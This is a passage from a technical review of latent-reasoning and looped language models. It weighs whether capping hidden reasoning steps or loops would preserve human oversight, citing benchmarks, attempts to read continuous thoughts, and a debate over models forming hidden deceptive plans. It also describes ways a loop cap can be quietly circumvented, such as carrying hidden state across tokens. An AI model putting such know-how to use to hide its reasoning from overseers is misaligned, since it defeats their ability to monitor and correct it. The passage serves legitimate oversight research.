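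The ProsQA result undercuts a popular explanation of Coconut's success, which is that a continuous thought can hold several paths at once, so that the model searches them in parallel. Hao and colleagues inferred this after making their model switch to text after one or two thoughts and recording which category it was likely to name next. In one problem, "lempus" led after the first thought with a probability of 0.33, but after the second the model gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. They also found that accuracy rose as thoughts replaced more of the written steps. But in that test the model was meant to write out any step that a thought didn't cover, so the test compared hidden steps with written ones and didn't isolate the effect of having more hidden steps.

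The model may still do some parallel search when the continuous thoughts are present. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's result shows only that it doesn't need this search to score well. A cap of zero thoughts wouldn't lower accuracy on ProsQA, but it also wouldn't give overseers any reasoning to read, because the model can answer correctly without writing any steps.

Models use more of the budget on other tasks. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought*, also stopped Coconut and CODI early, using models of up to 4 billion parameters. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday-knowledge questions, the first few steps were enough for most of the questions the models could solve. On GSM8K, the number of solved problems often kept growing up to the sixth step. Their measure counts a problem as solved if any stopping point gives the right answer, so it can't show whether later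 steps turn right answers into wrong ones.

### Three stages of hidden reasoning

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Fixed-Horizon Latent Reasoning*, looked for exactly that kind of harm. They followed a version of Coconut through six steps on ProsQA and recorded which categories each hidden state favoured. They describe three overlapping stages:

- **Frontier advancement**, in roughly the first four steps of their main example, brings in new categories further and further along the chain of facts.
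- **Candidate organisation**, around steps three to five, adds few new categories and shifts support among those already present, with possible answers gaining ground.
- **Answer revision**, around steps four to six, mostly moves support between answers that have already formed.

Later steps continued to change the leading candidate after the right answer had taken the lead. The correction rate (16.1%) was only slightly higher than the reversal rate (15.6%), so the extra computation achieved almost nothing overall. This evidence comes from ProsQA, where Dilgren and Wiegreffe found the thoughts unnecessary, although the two groups used different versions of Coconut.

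For each arithmetic problem, Chen and colleagues then looked back over the run and stopped at the first step that gave a correct answer. Accuracy was higher than with the full run for all six models they tested. But this method requires the answer key and credits lucky guesses that the model would have abandoned, so the result is an upper limit on what better stopping could achieve.

### What a lower cap costs

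The same study tests a cap more directly by making trained models always stop after four, five or six steps. SVAMP and MultiArith are other sets of arithmetic word problems, and SIM-CoT is a training method that adds supervision to the hidden reasoning.

| Model | GSM8K at 4 / 5 / 6 steps | SVAMP at 4 / 6 | MultiArith at 4 / 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 21.0 / 25.8 / 27.1 | 30.5 / 31.4 | 41.7 / 71.7 |
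| Coconut with SIM-CoT, GPT-2 | 27.9 / 34.6 / 38.2 | 40.1 / 40.7 | 92.8 / 92.8 |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 36.6 / 41.2 / 42.1 | 41.5 / 41.0 | 92.8 / 94.4 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT, GPT-2 | 35.3 / 39.1 / 39.2 | 41.3 / 40.0 | 89.4 / 91.7 |
| CODI, Llama 1B | 48.0 / 54.7 / 55.5 | 61.1 / 61.1 | 97.2 / 97.2 |
| CODI with SIM-CoT, Llama 1B | 51.1 / 54.6 / 55.6 | 61.5 / 61.1 | 97.8 / 97.2 |

On GSM8K, every model scores highest with six steps, and a cap of four lowers scores by 3.9 to 10.3 points. On SVAMP, the same cap makes little difference and sometimes helps slightly. On MultiArith, it lowers most models' scores little or not at all, but plain Coconut loses 30 points. The effect of a cap thus depends on both the task and the training method, so a developer couldn't predict it from the number of steps alone.

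Extra steps change many individual answers, but in the table they lower average accuracy by at most 1.3 points.

Chen and colleagues address this by letting the number of steps vary. A small predictor uses the hidden states so far to estimate how much progress remains, then sets the number of further steps. Compared with always running the full preset number, this method raised accuracy by up to 7.2 points (for Coconut on MultiArith) and cut the number of steps by 11% to 29%. On GSM8K, accuracy rose by between zero and 2.3 points.

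The predictor also helped under a tighter limit of four steps. CODI on GPT-2 scored 41.5% on GSM8K when it could stop sooner, compared with 36.6% when it had to use all four. A maximum can therefore reduce accuracy less than a fixed count of the same size. But neither Coconut model gained on GSM8K at that limit. Chen and colleagues also had to train a separate predictor for each model and task, using runs they had graded against the correct answers.

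### Cutting a safety classifier short

Arithmetic tests on small models are a narrow basis for judging a cap. Sai, Wen and Chen (2026), in *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, applied the method to CoLaGuard, an 8-billion-parameter model that checks whether a user's request or a chatbot's reply is harmful. They trained it on 127,000 examples with written reasons, using a curriculum like Coconut's to replace those reasons with six hidden steps. At each step, CoLaGuard blends the hidden state with an average of the embeddings of likely next words, which makes the vector more like the model's usual inputs.

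Sai and colleagues then stopped the trained model after zero, two, four or six steps. They scored it by macro-F1, which combines the share of flagged items that are harmful with the share of harmful items that the model flags, and weights each test set equally.

| Hidden steps | Macro-F1 | Time per query (milliseconds) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.92 | 236 |
| 2 | 82.31 | 256 |
| 4 | 82.43 | 294 |
| 6 | 83.78 | 342 |

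The full six steps added 2.86 points. Llama Guard 3, a classifier that doesn't reason, scored 75.55, which is 5.37 points below CoLaGuard with no hidden steps. About two-thirds of CoLaGuard's advantage over Llama Guard 3 therefore came from something other than the steps, most likely the training on written reasons. A comparison model that fed back plain hidden states, as Coconut does, scored 81.82 with six steps. Changing what is fed back into the network therefore added 1.96 points, not much less than the six steps added.

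Sai and colleagues interpret the steady rise as evidence that each step contributes. However, the increases were 1.39, 0.12 and 1.35 points, measured on a single trained model without margins of error, so the middle pair of steps may have contributed nothing.

Still, a gain of 2.86 points can matter in a filter that handles millions of messages. GuardReasoner, a similar model that writes out its reasons, scored 83.77 but took 4.4 seconds per query. A company would therefore have a strong commercial reason to prefer the model with hidden reasoning. It would then have a safety monitor whose reasoning nobody can read. Sai and colleagues acknowledge that biases inherited from the training data may be harder to detect in such a model.

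Stopping a trained model early measures how much it relies on the steps it was trained to use, which probably overstates how much a permanent cap would reduce performance. In training, CoLaGuard always produced its verdict after written reasons or hidden steps, so part of the drop in performance at zero steps may come from an unfamiliar format. A model trained for two steps from the start might also do better at two steps than CoLaGuard does when stopped there. Hao and colleagues instead retrained the model for each value of c, so their comparison mixes the effect of the steps with differences in how well the training worked. Estimating the effect of a cap properly would require training models with several step limits and running each of them at several step counts.

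### Reading continuous thoughts

A cap matters less if people can read the hidden steps anyway. Researchers usually try to read a thought by treating it as if the model were about to choose a word from it and listing the highest-scoring words. Dilgren and Wiegreffe give an example in which someone solves three crosswords at 10 minutes each and eight sudokus at 5 minutes each. The top words for three of Coconut's hidden states are the two subtotals, 30 and 40, and the answer, 70, in that order.

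They automated this search, checking whether the numbers in a known correct solution appeared in the right order among the ten highest-scoring words for each thought. They found a complete solution for 65% of the problems that Coconut on GPT-2 got right, or 93% if they counted numbers from the question as present. The other three models reached 65% to 71% with the question's numbers, but only 8% to 17% without them, because their thoughts tended to hold results but not the numbers that produced them. Solutions from unrelated problems turned up at most 8% of the time, so the matches weren't just coincidence.

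An overseer wouldn't have the correct solution to search for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe built a second method that proposes steps and tests each one by changing a number in the question. If a thought holds 10 × 3, changing the 10 to 12 should change its top word from 30 to 36. On Coconut with GPT-2, they could verify a full line of reasoning for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% when each had to pass all three.

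These results are encouraging, but weakest where an overseer would need them most. The second method verified reasoning up to 62 points less often when Coconut on GPT-2 gave a wrong answer. Moving Coconut from GPT-2 to the larger Llama model lowered the rate by as much as 49 points, although CODI's rate barely changed. Coconut and CODI both train on written solutions, which may be why their thoughts resemble those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe caution that models that learn hidden reasoning during pre-training may be harder to read. Their tests cover only elementary arithmetic, where a number can sum up a thought and the model has no incentive to conceal it.

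### Which steps cause the answer

Finding a number in a thought doesn't prove that the model uses it. Li, Bai and colleagues tested this by replacing one thought at a time with zeros and letting the rest of the run continue. On GSM8K, this changed 10% to 20% or more of the answers for several models, while on CommonsenseQA it mostly changed fewer than 10%. Some steps mattered more than others, and in several cases the middle ones mattered most. Larger models were less sensitive to the replacement.

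They also measured how a change at one step affected the model's support for the right answer at each later step. In written reasoning, the influence passed mainly from each step to the next. In the hidden versions it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early thought to the last one, because attention gives later positions direct access to earlier thoughts. Lowering a cap from six thoughts to four therefore doesn't simply remove the last third of a chain, since the final step may combine several earlier results.

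Li, Bai and colleagues also found that a model's output can start to favour an answer well before its hidden states settle on one, so the model may not have finished working out an answer that is readable at step two.

Replacing a thought with zeros is a crude test, since the model may fail only because it never receives such an input in normal use. In a more careful test, Chen and colleagues replaced a thought partway through a run with the embedding of its most likely word. This noticeably delayed the model's progress towards the right answer, while random changes of the same size had much less effect. The thought evidently carried useful information that its top word did not. The replacement is a small-scale version of what a cap does when it forces a model to emit a token in the middle of its reasoning, although these models could write only one token and had not been trained to continue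 from it.

### Letting the model decide when to stop

Continuous thoughts don't require Coconut's fixed count. In *Hybrid Reasoning Agents*, Zou, Qi and colleagues (2026) trained models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters that use tools such as web search and switch between text and hidden reasoning. The model writes a marker to begin a hidden stretch. The stretch has no preset length and ends when the next vector is closer to the embedding of a closing marker than to that of any other token.

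Across 11 benchmarks, Zou and colleagues report an average improvement of 10.4% over other agents, with 35.5% to 54.7% fewer tokens. These figures compare complete agents, not different latent budgets, so they don't measure how much a cap would reduce performance in this setting. Unlike Coconut's training, theirs pulls each hidden vector towards the embedding of the word it replaces. This helps with oversight because they can translate the hidden stretches into rough but readable text by looking up the nearest words.

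A developer could still cap the length of each hidden stretch. But the agent can use the stored keys and values from earlier stretches, so hidden reasoning could carry over from one stretch to the next, as it could in a capped model with persistent hidden memory.

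## Huginn: a loop count chosen at run time

Coconut is trained to use a set number of hidden steps, and running it with a different number takes it outside its training conditions. Geiping and colleagues built Huginn so that whoever runs it can choose the loop count for each request, which makes it a more direct test of whether an iteration cap can serve as an adjustable limit. Huginn is a research model with 3.5 billion parameters, trained in a single run on about 800 billion tokens, and it is far weaker than current commercial models.

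### From input to output

Huginn produces each token in four stages, which Geiping and colleagues write as

e = P(x)
s₀ = random noise
sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁), for i = 1, 2, … r
p = C(s_r)

P is the two input layers, which turn the text x into vectors e. The starting state, s₀, consists of random numbers. R is the four-layer core. On each loop, it joins the current state and e end to end, reduces the result to the normal width of 5,280 numbers and passes it through the four layers to get a new state. After r loops, the two output layers, C, turn the last state into probabilities for the next token.

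The core receives the input again on every loop. Geiping and colleagues explain why by comparing the process to gradient descent, which finds the lowest point of a function by taking repeated steps downhill. Each step requires the data that define the function, because the downhill direction is computed from them. Similarly, if the core received the question only at the start, its answer would depend on its starting state. Starting from a random state serves a related purpose, because it trains the core to reach much the same result wherever it begins.

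The core holds 1.5 billion of Huginn's 3.5 billion parameters. Each loop reuses the core's parameters, so 32 loops take about as much arithmetic as an ordinary model with 50 billion parameters.

### Training for many loop counts

The random loop counts in Huginn's training come from this formula:

τ ~ Normal(log 32 − σ²/2, σ), with σ = 1/2
r = 1 + Poisson(e^τ)

The first line draws a random target, and the second draws a whole number near it. Half the draws are below about 29. The formula implies that roughly one training step in twenty uses more than 64 loops and only about one in several hundred uses more than 128. Sixty-four loops is therefore twice the training average but still within the range Huginn was trained on.

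Training through dozens of loops would take a lot of memory, so gradients pass back through only the last eight. *On Recent Results in LLM Latent Reasoning* (Arike, 2025), a review of hidden-reasoning designs, argues that such gradients can't encourage complex hidden planning because they never reach the first loop. This is only partly reassuring, because the early loops use the same weights as the late ones, so training still changes them. But it gives an early loop no direct credit for work that becomes useful more than eight loops later. Arike adds that the eight-loop limit may reflect a small budget, and that a developer could raise it in later training.

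Adding loops also doesn't guarantee that a model does useful computation in them. Geiping and colleagues abandoned two earlier runs. In the first, the core gave every token the same hidden state. In the second, the core learned to ignore the state it received from the previous loop, so it predicted text equally well with 1 loop or 32. Capping that model's loop count would not have worsened its predictions or limited its reasoning, even though each loop added to its nominal depth. Changes to the normalisation and a lower learning rate fixed the problem in the third run.

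### Where accuracy levels off

The table gives Huginn's accuracy in percent at different loop counts. SciQ has science questions that mostly need recall, and ARC-Challenge has harder ones. HellaSwag involves picking the most sensible ending to a passage, and MMLU covers school and professional subjects. On GSM8K, Huginn wrote out its reasoning.

| Loops | SciQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Challenge | MMLU | GSM8K, with written reasoning |
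|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47.1 | 29.3 | 24.1 | 23.6 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 80.0 | 43.5 | 28.0 | 23.4 | near 0 |
| 8 | 92.1 | 58.5 | 35.2 | 25.3 | – |
| 16 | 93.9 | 64.7 | 37.7 | 31.3 | – |
| 32 | 93.5 | 65.2 | 38.2 | 31.4 | 42.1 |
| Guessing | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |

Accuracy on SciQ has nearly peaked by 8 loops. Accuracy on GSM8K has barely risen by 4 loops, and most of its gain comes somewhere between 4 and 32. A version of Huginn made by averaging several late checkpoints scored 46.9% on GSM8K at 32 loops and 47.2% at 64, so accuracy on this harder task has also levelled off by 32. Geiping and colleagues found the same S-shaped curve on every task, with little change at first, then a steep rise, then a plateau. Lowering the loop count from 32 to 16 would hardly affect scores on the four multiple-choice tests, but lowering it from 8 to 4 would reduce three of them a lot.

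The number of loops at which accuracy plateaus also depends on the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, accuracy stops rising after 8 to 12 loops if the prompt contains only the question, after about 20 with one worked example, and after about 32 with 25 to 50 examples. A developer who chose a cap by testing on short questions could set it too low for users who supply long documents.

More loops can't provide facts that Huginn never learned. On OpenBookQA, another set of science questions, supplying a relevant fact raised accuracy from 38.2% to 49.2% with the loop count fixed at 32.

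Geiping and colleagues ran Huginn on ARC-Challenge with as many as 1,024 loops, equivalent to 4,100 layers. Accuracy stayed between 37.0% and 37.9% from 32 loops upwards, so the state evidently doesn't drift into nonsense, even at loop counts that training almost certainly never reached. The longest run had 31 times as many layers as the 32-loop run, with no gain in accuracy, which shows that depth can increase greatly without improving performance. However, this was a poor test of whether extreme depth adds ability, since accuracy on this benchmark levels off so early. The stability result also applies only to Huginn, and later looped models such as Ouro need their own tests.

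### Lowering the count after training

Geiping and colleagues also trained a version of Huginn with the same layers and data but only a single pass through the core. They stopped training it after 180 billion tokens, so it can be compared with Huginn at the same token count.

| After 180 billion tokens | SciQ | HellaSwag | ARC-Easy | GSM8K, with written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twin trained with one pass | 73.2 | 37.3 | 46.4 | 2.2 |
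| Huginn cut to one loop | 54.1 | 29.2 | 34.0 | 0.2 |
| Huginn at 32 loops | 80.6 | 48.8 | 53.6 | 10.2 |

Geiping and colleagues emphasise the gap between the twin and Huginn at 32 loops, which scores almost five times as high on GSM8K. The two models have the same number of parameters, but Huginn uses far more computation, so the comparison doesn't show whether a developer would gain more from adding loops or from using a bigger model.

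The first two rows matter more for a cap. Huginn at one loop is much worse than a network of the same size trained for one pass, because Huginn was almost never trained with so few loops. It scores 26 points lower on SciQ with one loop than with 32, and 19 of those points would not have been lost if the developer had trained it for the low count from the start. An operator who cuts the count to one therefore loses more points than the hidden computation added.

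Almost all of Huginn's improvement on ARC-Easy during later training depended on looping. Between 180 and 800 billion tokens, its score rose from 53.6% to 69.9% at 32 loops, but only from 34.0% to 34.9% at one loop. A cap of one loop would therefore have held the model's ability almost constant as training continued, but it would also have left the operator with a model hardly worth using.

### Stopping when the output settles

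An operator doesn't have to use the same count for every token. Huginn can compare its predictions after each loop with those after the loop before, and stop once they hardly differ. Geiping and colleagues measure the difference with the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

KL = Σ p_new(w) × log(p_new(w) / p_old(w))

where the sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. The divergence is zero if the two sets of probabilities are identical, and the software stops looping when it falls below 0.0005. Huginn needed no extra training for this.

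On GSM8K, the rule lowered the averaged model's accuracy from 46.6% to 44.4%. A stricter threshold of 0.00001 gave 45.9%. A simpler rule, which checked only whether the top-ranked token had stopped changing, scored between 26.5% and 41.9%, depending on its setting. The same token can therefore rank first for several loops before the computation has finished.

The number of loops varied with the subject. Questions from MMLU's moral scenarios took an average of 3.5 more loops than its high-school maths questions. In one example, a user asked something unsafe, and Huginn's states took especially long to settle around the word "wrong" before it refused. This is only one example, but it is a reason not to set a cap from maths scores alone, because a cap that doesn't harm arithmetic might still cut short the processing behind a refusal. Geiping and colleagues didn't test refusals at low loop counts.

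In *Two-Scale Latent Dynamics for Recurrent-Depth Transformers*, Pappone, Crisostomi and Rodolà (2025) studied how the hidden state settles as layers loop. They trained a 12-layer model of about GPT-2's size in which three groups of middle layers loop separately, then measured how far each loop moved the hidden state and in what direction. The steps shrank quickly, usually within 5 to 10 loops. Late in training, each step pointed roughly 50 to 60 degrees away from the one before, so the state followed a tight spiral instead of a straight line towards a fixed point.

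Step size alone is an unreliable stopping signal because the steps can level off at a small size while the state is still changing direction. Pappone and colleagues stop the loop when the difference between consecutive steps is small twice in a row. Loosening the threshold cut the time per token from about 580 to 360 milliseconds while predicting text almost as well, and their rule was faster than the divergence rule.

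The early shrinkage suggests that most loops beyond the tenth make small refinements, at least in this model. But Pappone and colleagues averaged over all tokens in ordinary web text and didn't test reasoning. In Huginn, the latent states of many tokens settle at a point, while those of some tokens in harder questions go into orbits, such as the "3" in a maths problem about a three-egg omelette. A cap based on the average token could cut computation short for the few tokens that use the loops most.

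Some tokens may never settle, so an operator who uses an adaptive rule still needs a cap to guarantee a maximum.

### Maths without written reasoning

The GSM8K scores above combine looping with writing. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) tested looping without the writing. They instructed Huginn to return only the final answer and gave it eight examples that did the same. Accuracy was 3.11% at 4 loops, 4.47% at 8, 4.78% at 16 and 4.93% at 32. From 32 to 256 loops, it stayed between 4.62% and 4.93%. The test has 1,319 problems, so going from 4 loops to 32 produced 24 more correct answers.

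For comparison, Lu and colleagues report 24.9% with written reasoning, or 38.1% with more lenient marking of the answer's format. They list this result under 64 loops, but it matches to the last digit a score that Geiping and colleagues report for 32. Lu and colleagues probably took it from there, in which case the prompts with and without written reasoning may differ in other ways too. Even so, such differences would not easily explain a gap of 20 to 33 points.

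Lu and colleagues also looked for signs of step-by-step reasoning inside the loops. For a question such as 2 × 3 + 1, a model that works in stages should favour 6 first and 7 later. They took 67 one-digit problems that Huginn had answered correctly and tracked how highly it ranked the intermediate result and the final answer over 16 loops. Both rose quickly together, and the final answer generally ranked higher from the start. The order briefly reversed around the sixth loop, which might mean that the model was rechecking its answer, but they did not explain the reversal.

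The reading of Huginn's hidden states depended heavily on the method. Scoring the state directly against the vocabulary gave sensible numbers after the core's first three layers, but words such as "friendships" after the fourth. Passing the fourth layer's state through Huginn's output layers first gave numbers again. An overseer with only one of these methods could mistake a readable state for noise.

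Lu and colleagues say their results don't rule out hidden reasoning, which may be too subtle or too spread out for their tools to detect. The problems were also very easy, and a model might recall the answer to 2 × 3 + 1 without any intermediate step. Huginn got only 19% of the full set right, so the 67 problems may have been mostly ones it could recall.

The 4.93% may also understate how much reasoning could fit into 32 loops, because Geiping and colleagues trained Huginn to predict text, not specifically to solve problems in its hidden states. With CODI, which does train a model for that, the much smaller GPT-2 scored 42.2% on a version of GSM8K. Geiping and colleagues propose training Huginn to absorb written reasoning into its loops. If that worked, Huginn would be capable of much more hidden reasoning under the same cap than Lu and colleagues found.

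### Does depth replace writing or add to it?

An exchange under Arike's review concerned the effect of such a change on oversight. Arike had worried that designs like Huginn and Coconut would improve reasoning but leave less of it in readable text. The pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, who introduced the direct vocabulary reading that Lu and colleagues later used, replied that this depends on whether hidden and written reasoning are substitutes or complements.

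If two models are equally capable, the one that does some of its reasoning in hidden loops needs to write less. But nostalgebraist pointed out that developers don't hold capability constant. GPT-4 could presumably do in one pass some things that GPT-3.5 had to write out, but people gave it harder problems that still required writing, rather than having it write less. On this view, an overseer should care about what the best available model writes when it uses as much text as is useful, and that could be just as informative as before.

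nostalgebraist also suggested, less confidently, why text might remain useful however many loops a model can run. A hidden state has a fixed size, while a written chain of thought can grow with the problem. A task that involves collecting a long list of intermediate results and then combining them will eventually overflow the hidden state. The stored keys and values for written tokens keep growing, so the model can look up any earlier result.

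Arike accepted that comparing two very different models at equal capability makes little sense, but defended the comparison for a larger group of models. If a company can choose among several designs that are all good enough for its purposes, Arike would want it to pick the one that can do the least in a single pass, even if they all write equally long explanations, because that model is least able to form a hidden deceptive plan.

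The two positions are compatible, because nostalgebraist's argument is about whether written reasoning stays informative, while Arike's is about how much a model can do without it. A deeper model could write more and also hide more. Arike's rule in effect favors a low cap, provided the company has more than one "good enough" design to choose from.

nostalgebraist and Arike both looked to Huginn's benchmark results for evidence. Geiping and colleagues list GSM8K twice, once under its plain name and once labelled as chain of thought. Huginn scores 28.2% on the first and 34.6% on the second, while OLMo, an ordinary model with 7 billion parameters, stays at about 29%. nostalgebraist cautiously took this as a sign that loops make written reasoning more useful. Arike found it odd that OLMo gained nothing from a chain of thought. The likely explanation is that both versions allow written reasoning,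 so the difference between Huginn's two scores would reflect the prompts. Lu and colleagues took their written-reasoning score from the plain version, and when they suppressed written reasoning, Huginn's accuracy fell to about 5%.

Comparing loop counts gives better evidence. With written reasoning, going from 4 loops to 32 raises Huginn's GSM8K score from almost nothing to 42%. Without it, the same change adds less than 2 points. So in Huginn, extra loops mostly improve the written reasoning, as nostalgebraist suggested. Some of the gain probably comes from basic fluency, because a model that struggles to finish a sentence sensibly can't write a useful solution. The pattern could change if a developer rewarded Huginn for answering without written reasoning.

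### What the operator controls

Users can change the loop count with one argument when they call the model. According to the developers' model card, tomg-group-umd's *huginn 0125*, answers are very coarse below 4 loops and improve up to about 64 loops if the prompt contains enough to reason about. Going higher is generally harmless but doesn't improve the answers further.

Huginn generates text faster with fewer loops. On one workstation graphics card, it produced 1,327 tokens per second at 4 loops and 201 at 32. Speed therefore favours a low cap for easy work, and the plateau leaves little reason to go far beyond 64 loops. A cap between those points reduces performance enough that users would notice.

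Lowering the cap on Huginn's loops, however, reduces its written and hidden reasoning together, because the model needs those loops to write good reasoning. At 4 loops, it solves almost no GSM8K problems, however much it writes. The lower cap doesn't have the hoped-for effect of making the model write out what it can no longer do silently. At 32 loops, Huginn already needs text for nearly all the maths it can do. Its written reasoning is best at or near the loop count that gives the best performance.

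That result comes from a modest range of depths. Huginn does the equivalent of 36 layers of computation at 8 loops and 260 layers at 64 loops, while Qwen3-235B has 94 layers and doesn't loop. Huginn's depth is 132 layers at the average loop count used in training. Arike gave this as its maximum, but anyone with the weights can run more loops.

They can also switch on an option that starts each token's loops from the previous token's final state. A limit of 32 loops per token then no longer bounds the whole chain, as with a persistent hidden memory. The option works without retraining, and Huginn's GSM8K score stayed at 46.6% with it on. Further training might make the option improve accuracy, and nobody could tell from a cap on loops per token that it had been turned on.

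Geiping and colleagues acknowledge that hidden reasoning may make oversight harder. They reply that ordinary transformers also compute in hidden layers, and that researchers will need tools for reading those layers anyway. They didn't test whether Huginn's written reasoning becomes more or less informative as the loop count changes. Huginn would suit such a test well because the same weights can run at 16, 32 and 64 loops with similar scores on most benchmarks. A researcher could compare its written reasoning at those loop counts and check whether the text becomes less informative to a monitor as the hidden computation grows.

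## Ouro, Parcae and LoopCoder-v2: what each extra loop is worth

Huginn's developers trained it for about 32 loops, and its accuracy hardly changes from there up to 1,024. Several later looped models run far fewer. Nanbeige4.2-3B, an open model from July 2026, goes through its layers twice, as does LoopCoder-v2. Ouro makes four passes, and Parcae usually makes eight. Removing one or two loops from such a model cuts a large share of its hidden computation, so how much a low cap hurts performance depends on what each of those loops contributes.

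The measured benefit of extra loops depends heavily on whether a comparison matches parameters or compute. A parameter-matched comparison tests a looped model against an ordinary one with the same number of stored weights. The looped model does more arithmetic per token, so if it wins, the extra arithmetic may be the only reason. A compute-matched comparison gives both models the same amount of arithmetic, and the looped model then usually has fewer weights because it reuses them. A cap on loops tends to look less harmful in compute-matched comparisons, since they account for a developer's ability to use the saved arithmetic on something else.

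### Ouro's four passes and its exit gate

Ouro is a family of looped models from ByteDance. A September 2026 article on looped transformers by the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka describes the version with 2.6 billion parameters, which sends every token through the same 48 layers four times. This gives it the depth of a 192-layer model with only 48 layers of weights. Ouro loops the whole stack, unlike Huginn, which loops only its middle layers. After each pass, a small trained component called the exit gate assigns a probability to stopping there. The output comes from the pass at which the sum of these probabilities crosses a threshold.

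The gate apparently doesn't limit hidden computation in the released software, although it looks like an automatic limit. Raschka notes that the public code computes all four passes and only then selects an output. A token that "exits" after the second pass has therefore gone through all four, so estimating Ouro's depth from its exit points would give too low a figure.

Stopping early for real is harder because servers process many users' tokens together, and tokens that need different numbers of loops can't share one uniform forward pass. Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *Depth-Adaptive Inference of Looped Language Models via Continuous Depth Batching*, built a scheduler that takes each token out of the loop when it finishes and can put a waiting token in its place. The possible speedup is at most

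maximum loops ÷ average loops

so a model with a limit of four and an average of 2.5 could run up to 1.6 times as fast. The scheduler achieved up to 99% of the available speedup on a 1.4-billion-parameter Ouro and 83% to 96% on Huginn.

Such software weakens one financial reason to limit hidden depth. If a developer pays for the average number of loops instead of the maximum, it can raise the maximum and let a few difficult tokens run for a long time at little extra cost.

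### What Parcae loses when it stops early

Prairie, Novack and colleagues (2026), in *Parcae*, measured how a looped model's predictions get worse as the loop count falls. Parcae has opening layers, a looped core and closing layers, like Huginn. Its hidden state changes on each loop according to

h_(t+1) = A·h_t + B·e + R(h_t, e)

Here h_t is the state after t loops, e is the output of the opening layers, and R is what the core's attention and feed-forward steps contribute. A and B are matrices that scale the old state and the input. If A enlarges the state even slightly, many loops can make it grow uncontrollably, which had been ruining training runs. In the failed runs that Prairie and colleagues examined, the learned A had a scaling factor of at least 1. Parcae only allows scaling factors between 0 and 1, so multiplying by A can only shrink the state.

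They then trained models with different average loop counts and ran each one with anything from 1 to 24 loops. A simple law fitted the results closely:

L(T) = L∞ + Z·e^(−zT)

T is the number of loops at run time, and L(T) is the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts unseen text. L∞ is the level at which the loss settles after many loops. Z sets how much of the loss looping can remove, and z sets how fast looping removes it. Each extra loop multiplies the gap between L(T) and L∞ by e^(−z).

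A Parcae model with 140 million parameters, trained for an average of eight loops, had losses of 3.28 at one loop, 2.97 at four and 2.95 at eight. Solving for the three unknowns with these three measurements gives L∞ ≈ 2.95, Z ≈ 0.83 and z ≈ 0.93. Each loop therefore reduces the excess loss above L∞ to about 40% of its previous value.

| Cap | Loss | Loss given up compared with 8 loops | Drop in the typical probability of the right token |
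|---|---|---|---|
| 1 loop | 3.28 (measured) | 0.33 | 28% |
| 2 loops | 3.08 (from the law) | 0.13 | 12% |
| 4 loops | 2.97 (measured) | 0.02 | 2% |
| 8 loops | 2.95 (measured) | 0 | 0% |

The published losses have only two decimal places, so the figure for a cap of two could be anywhere from about 0.10 to 0.15. Even with that uncertainty, halving the loop count barely raises the loss, while cutting it to a quarter or an eighth raises it a lot.

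Part of the 0.33 increase in loss at one loop arises because this Parcae model was rarely trained with so few loops. At one loop, it passes each token through six layers, two from each part. Prairie and colleagues also trained an ordinary six-layer transformer of the same width on the same data, and its loss was about 3.07. Training an ordinary model from the start would therefore avoid about 0.21 of the increase, so only 0.12 is the benefit of looping. At two loops, Parcae's loss is roughly the same as the ordinary model's. Huginn showed the same pattern when its developers compared it with a matching model trained for a single pass.

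The training method can greatly change how much a low loop cap raises a model's loss, with almost no effect at the model's normal setting. An earlier version of the same model was trained with one random loop count for each group of texts. Its loss was 2.97 at eight loops but 8.99 at one, which is close to useless. When Prairie and colleagues drew a separate count for each text, the loss at one loop fell to 3.38, while the loss at eight loops barely changed (2.98).

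Parcae also reports a flaw in the sampling procedure it took from Huginn. The procedure always ran the loops that carry gradients and added a random number of other loops before them. With eight gradient-carrying loops, a model is never trained with fewer than eight in total, which may explain some of Huginn's weakness at one and four loops. Drawing the total count from the full range improved small Parcae models at 4, 16 and 64 loops and left them almost unchanged at eight. A developer who wanted an adjustable loop limit could therefore lose much less performance at low settings by including low loop counts in training.

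### Why the gains stop near the trained count

At all four sizes they tested, from 140 million to 1.3 billion parameters, Prairie and colleagues found that improvement levelled off near the average loop count used in training. The settled loss L∞ differed from the measured loss at that count by only 0.16% on average for models with 140 million parameters, and by 0.05% for those with 370 million. They therefore rewrote the law so that it depends on the ratio of the two counts:

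L(T) = L_train + Z·e^(−zT/μ)

where μ is the average trained count and L_train is the loss that a separate formula predicts for a model trained that way. In this version z applies to the whole trained count instead of a single loop, and for the model above it comes to about 7.4. By the time T reaches μ, the second term has shrunk to less than a thousandth of Z.

The likely reason is that training rewards good predictions only after roughly μ loops, so the core learns to bring its state close to a resting point by then and isn't trained to use further loops for anything else. Prairie and colleagues note that a stable linear system also approaches its resting point exponentially, though they call the connection speculative.

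Because the law depends on a ratio, the same cap raises loss more for a model trained with more loops. With the constants above, a cap of four raises loss by about 0.02 if the model was trained with eight loops and by about 0.07 if it was trained with twelve. The law is less reliable for small differences. Its predictions for models outside the fit were off by 0.85% to 1.31% on average, which at a loss of 3 is more than the whole increase from cutting eight loops to four. Most of that error comes from L_train, and replacing it with the model's measured loss reduced the error to between 0.10% and 0.17%.

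Training for more loops doesn't necessarily make them useful either. In early experiments, Prairie and colleagues raised the average number of loops from 8 to 32 while passing gradients back through only the last four. The loss rose very slightly, from 2.453 to 2.458, even though the model did several times as much hidden computation. With the average fixed at 20, passing gradients through 12 loops instead of 4 lowered the loss from 2.500 to 2.474. The number of loops can therefore be a poor guide to how much they help the model, and a developer can get more out of the same cap by using more memory in training.

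### More loops or more data?

Parcae at eight loops consistently does better than ordinary transformers with the same number of parameters and the same training data. On Core, a collection of language, knowledge and reasoning tests, it scores 1.0 point higher at 140 million parameters and 3.0 points higher at 1.3 billion. The 770-million-parameter version scores 25.1, nearly as high as an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion parameters (25.5).

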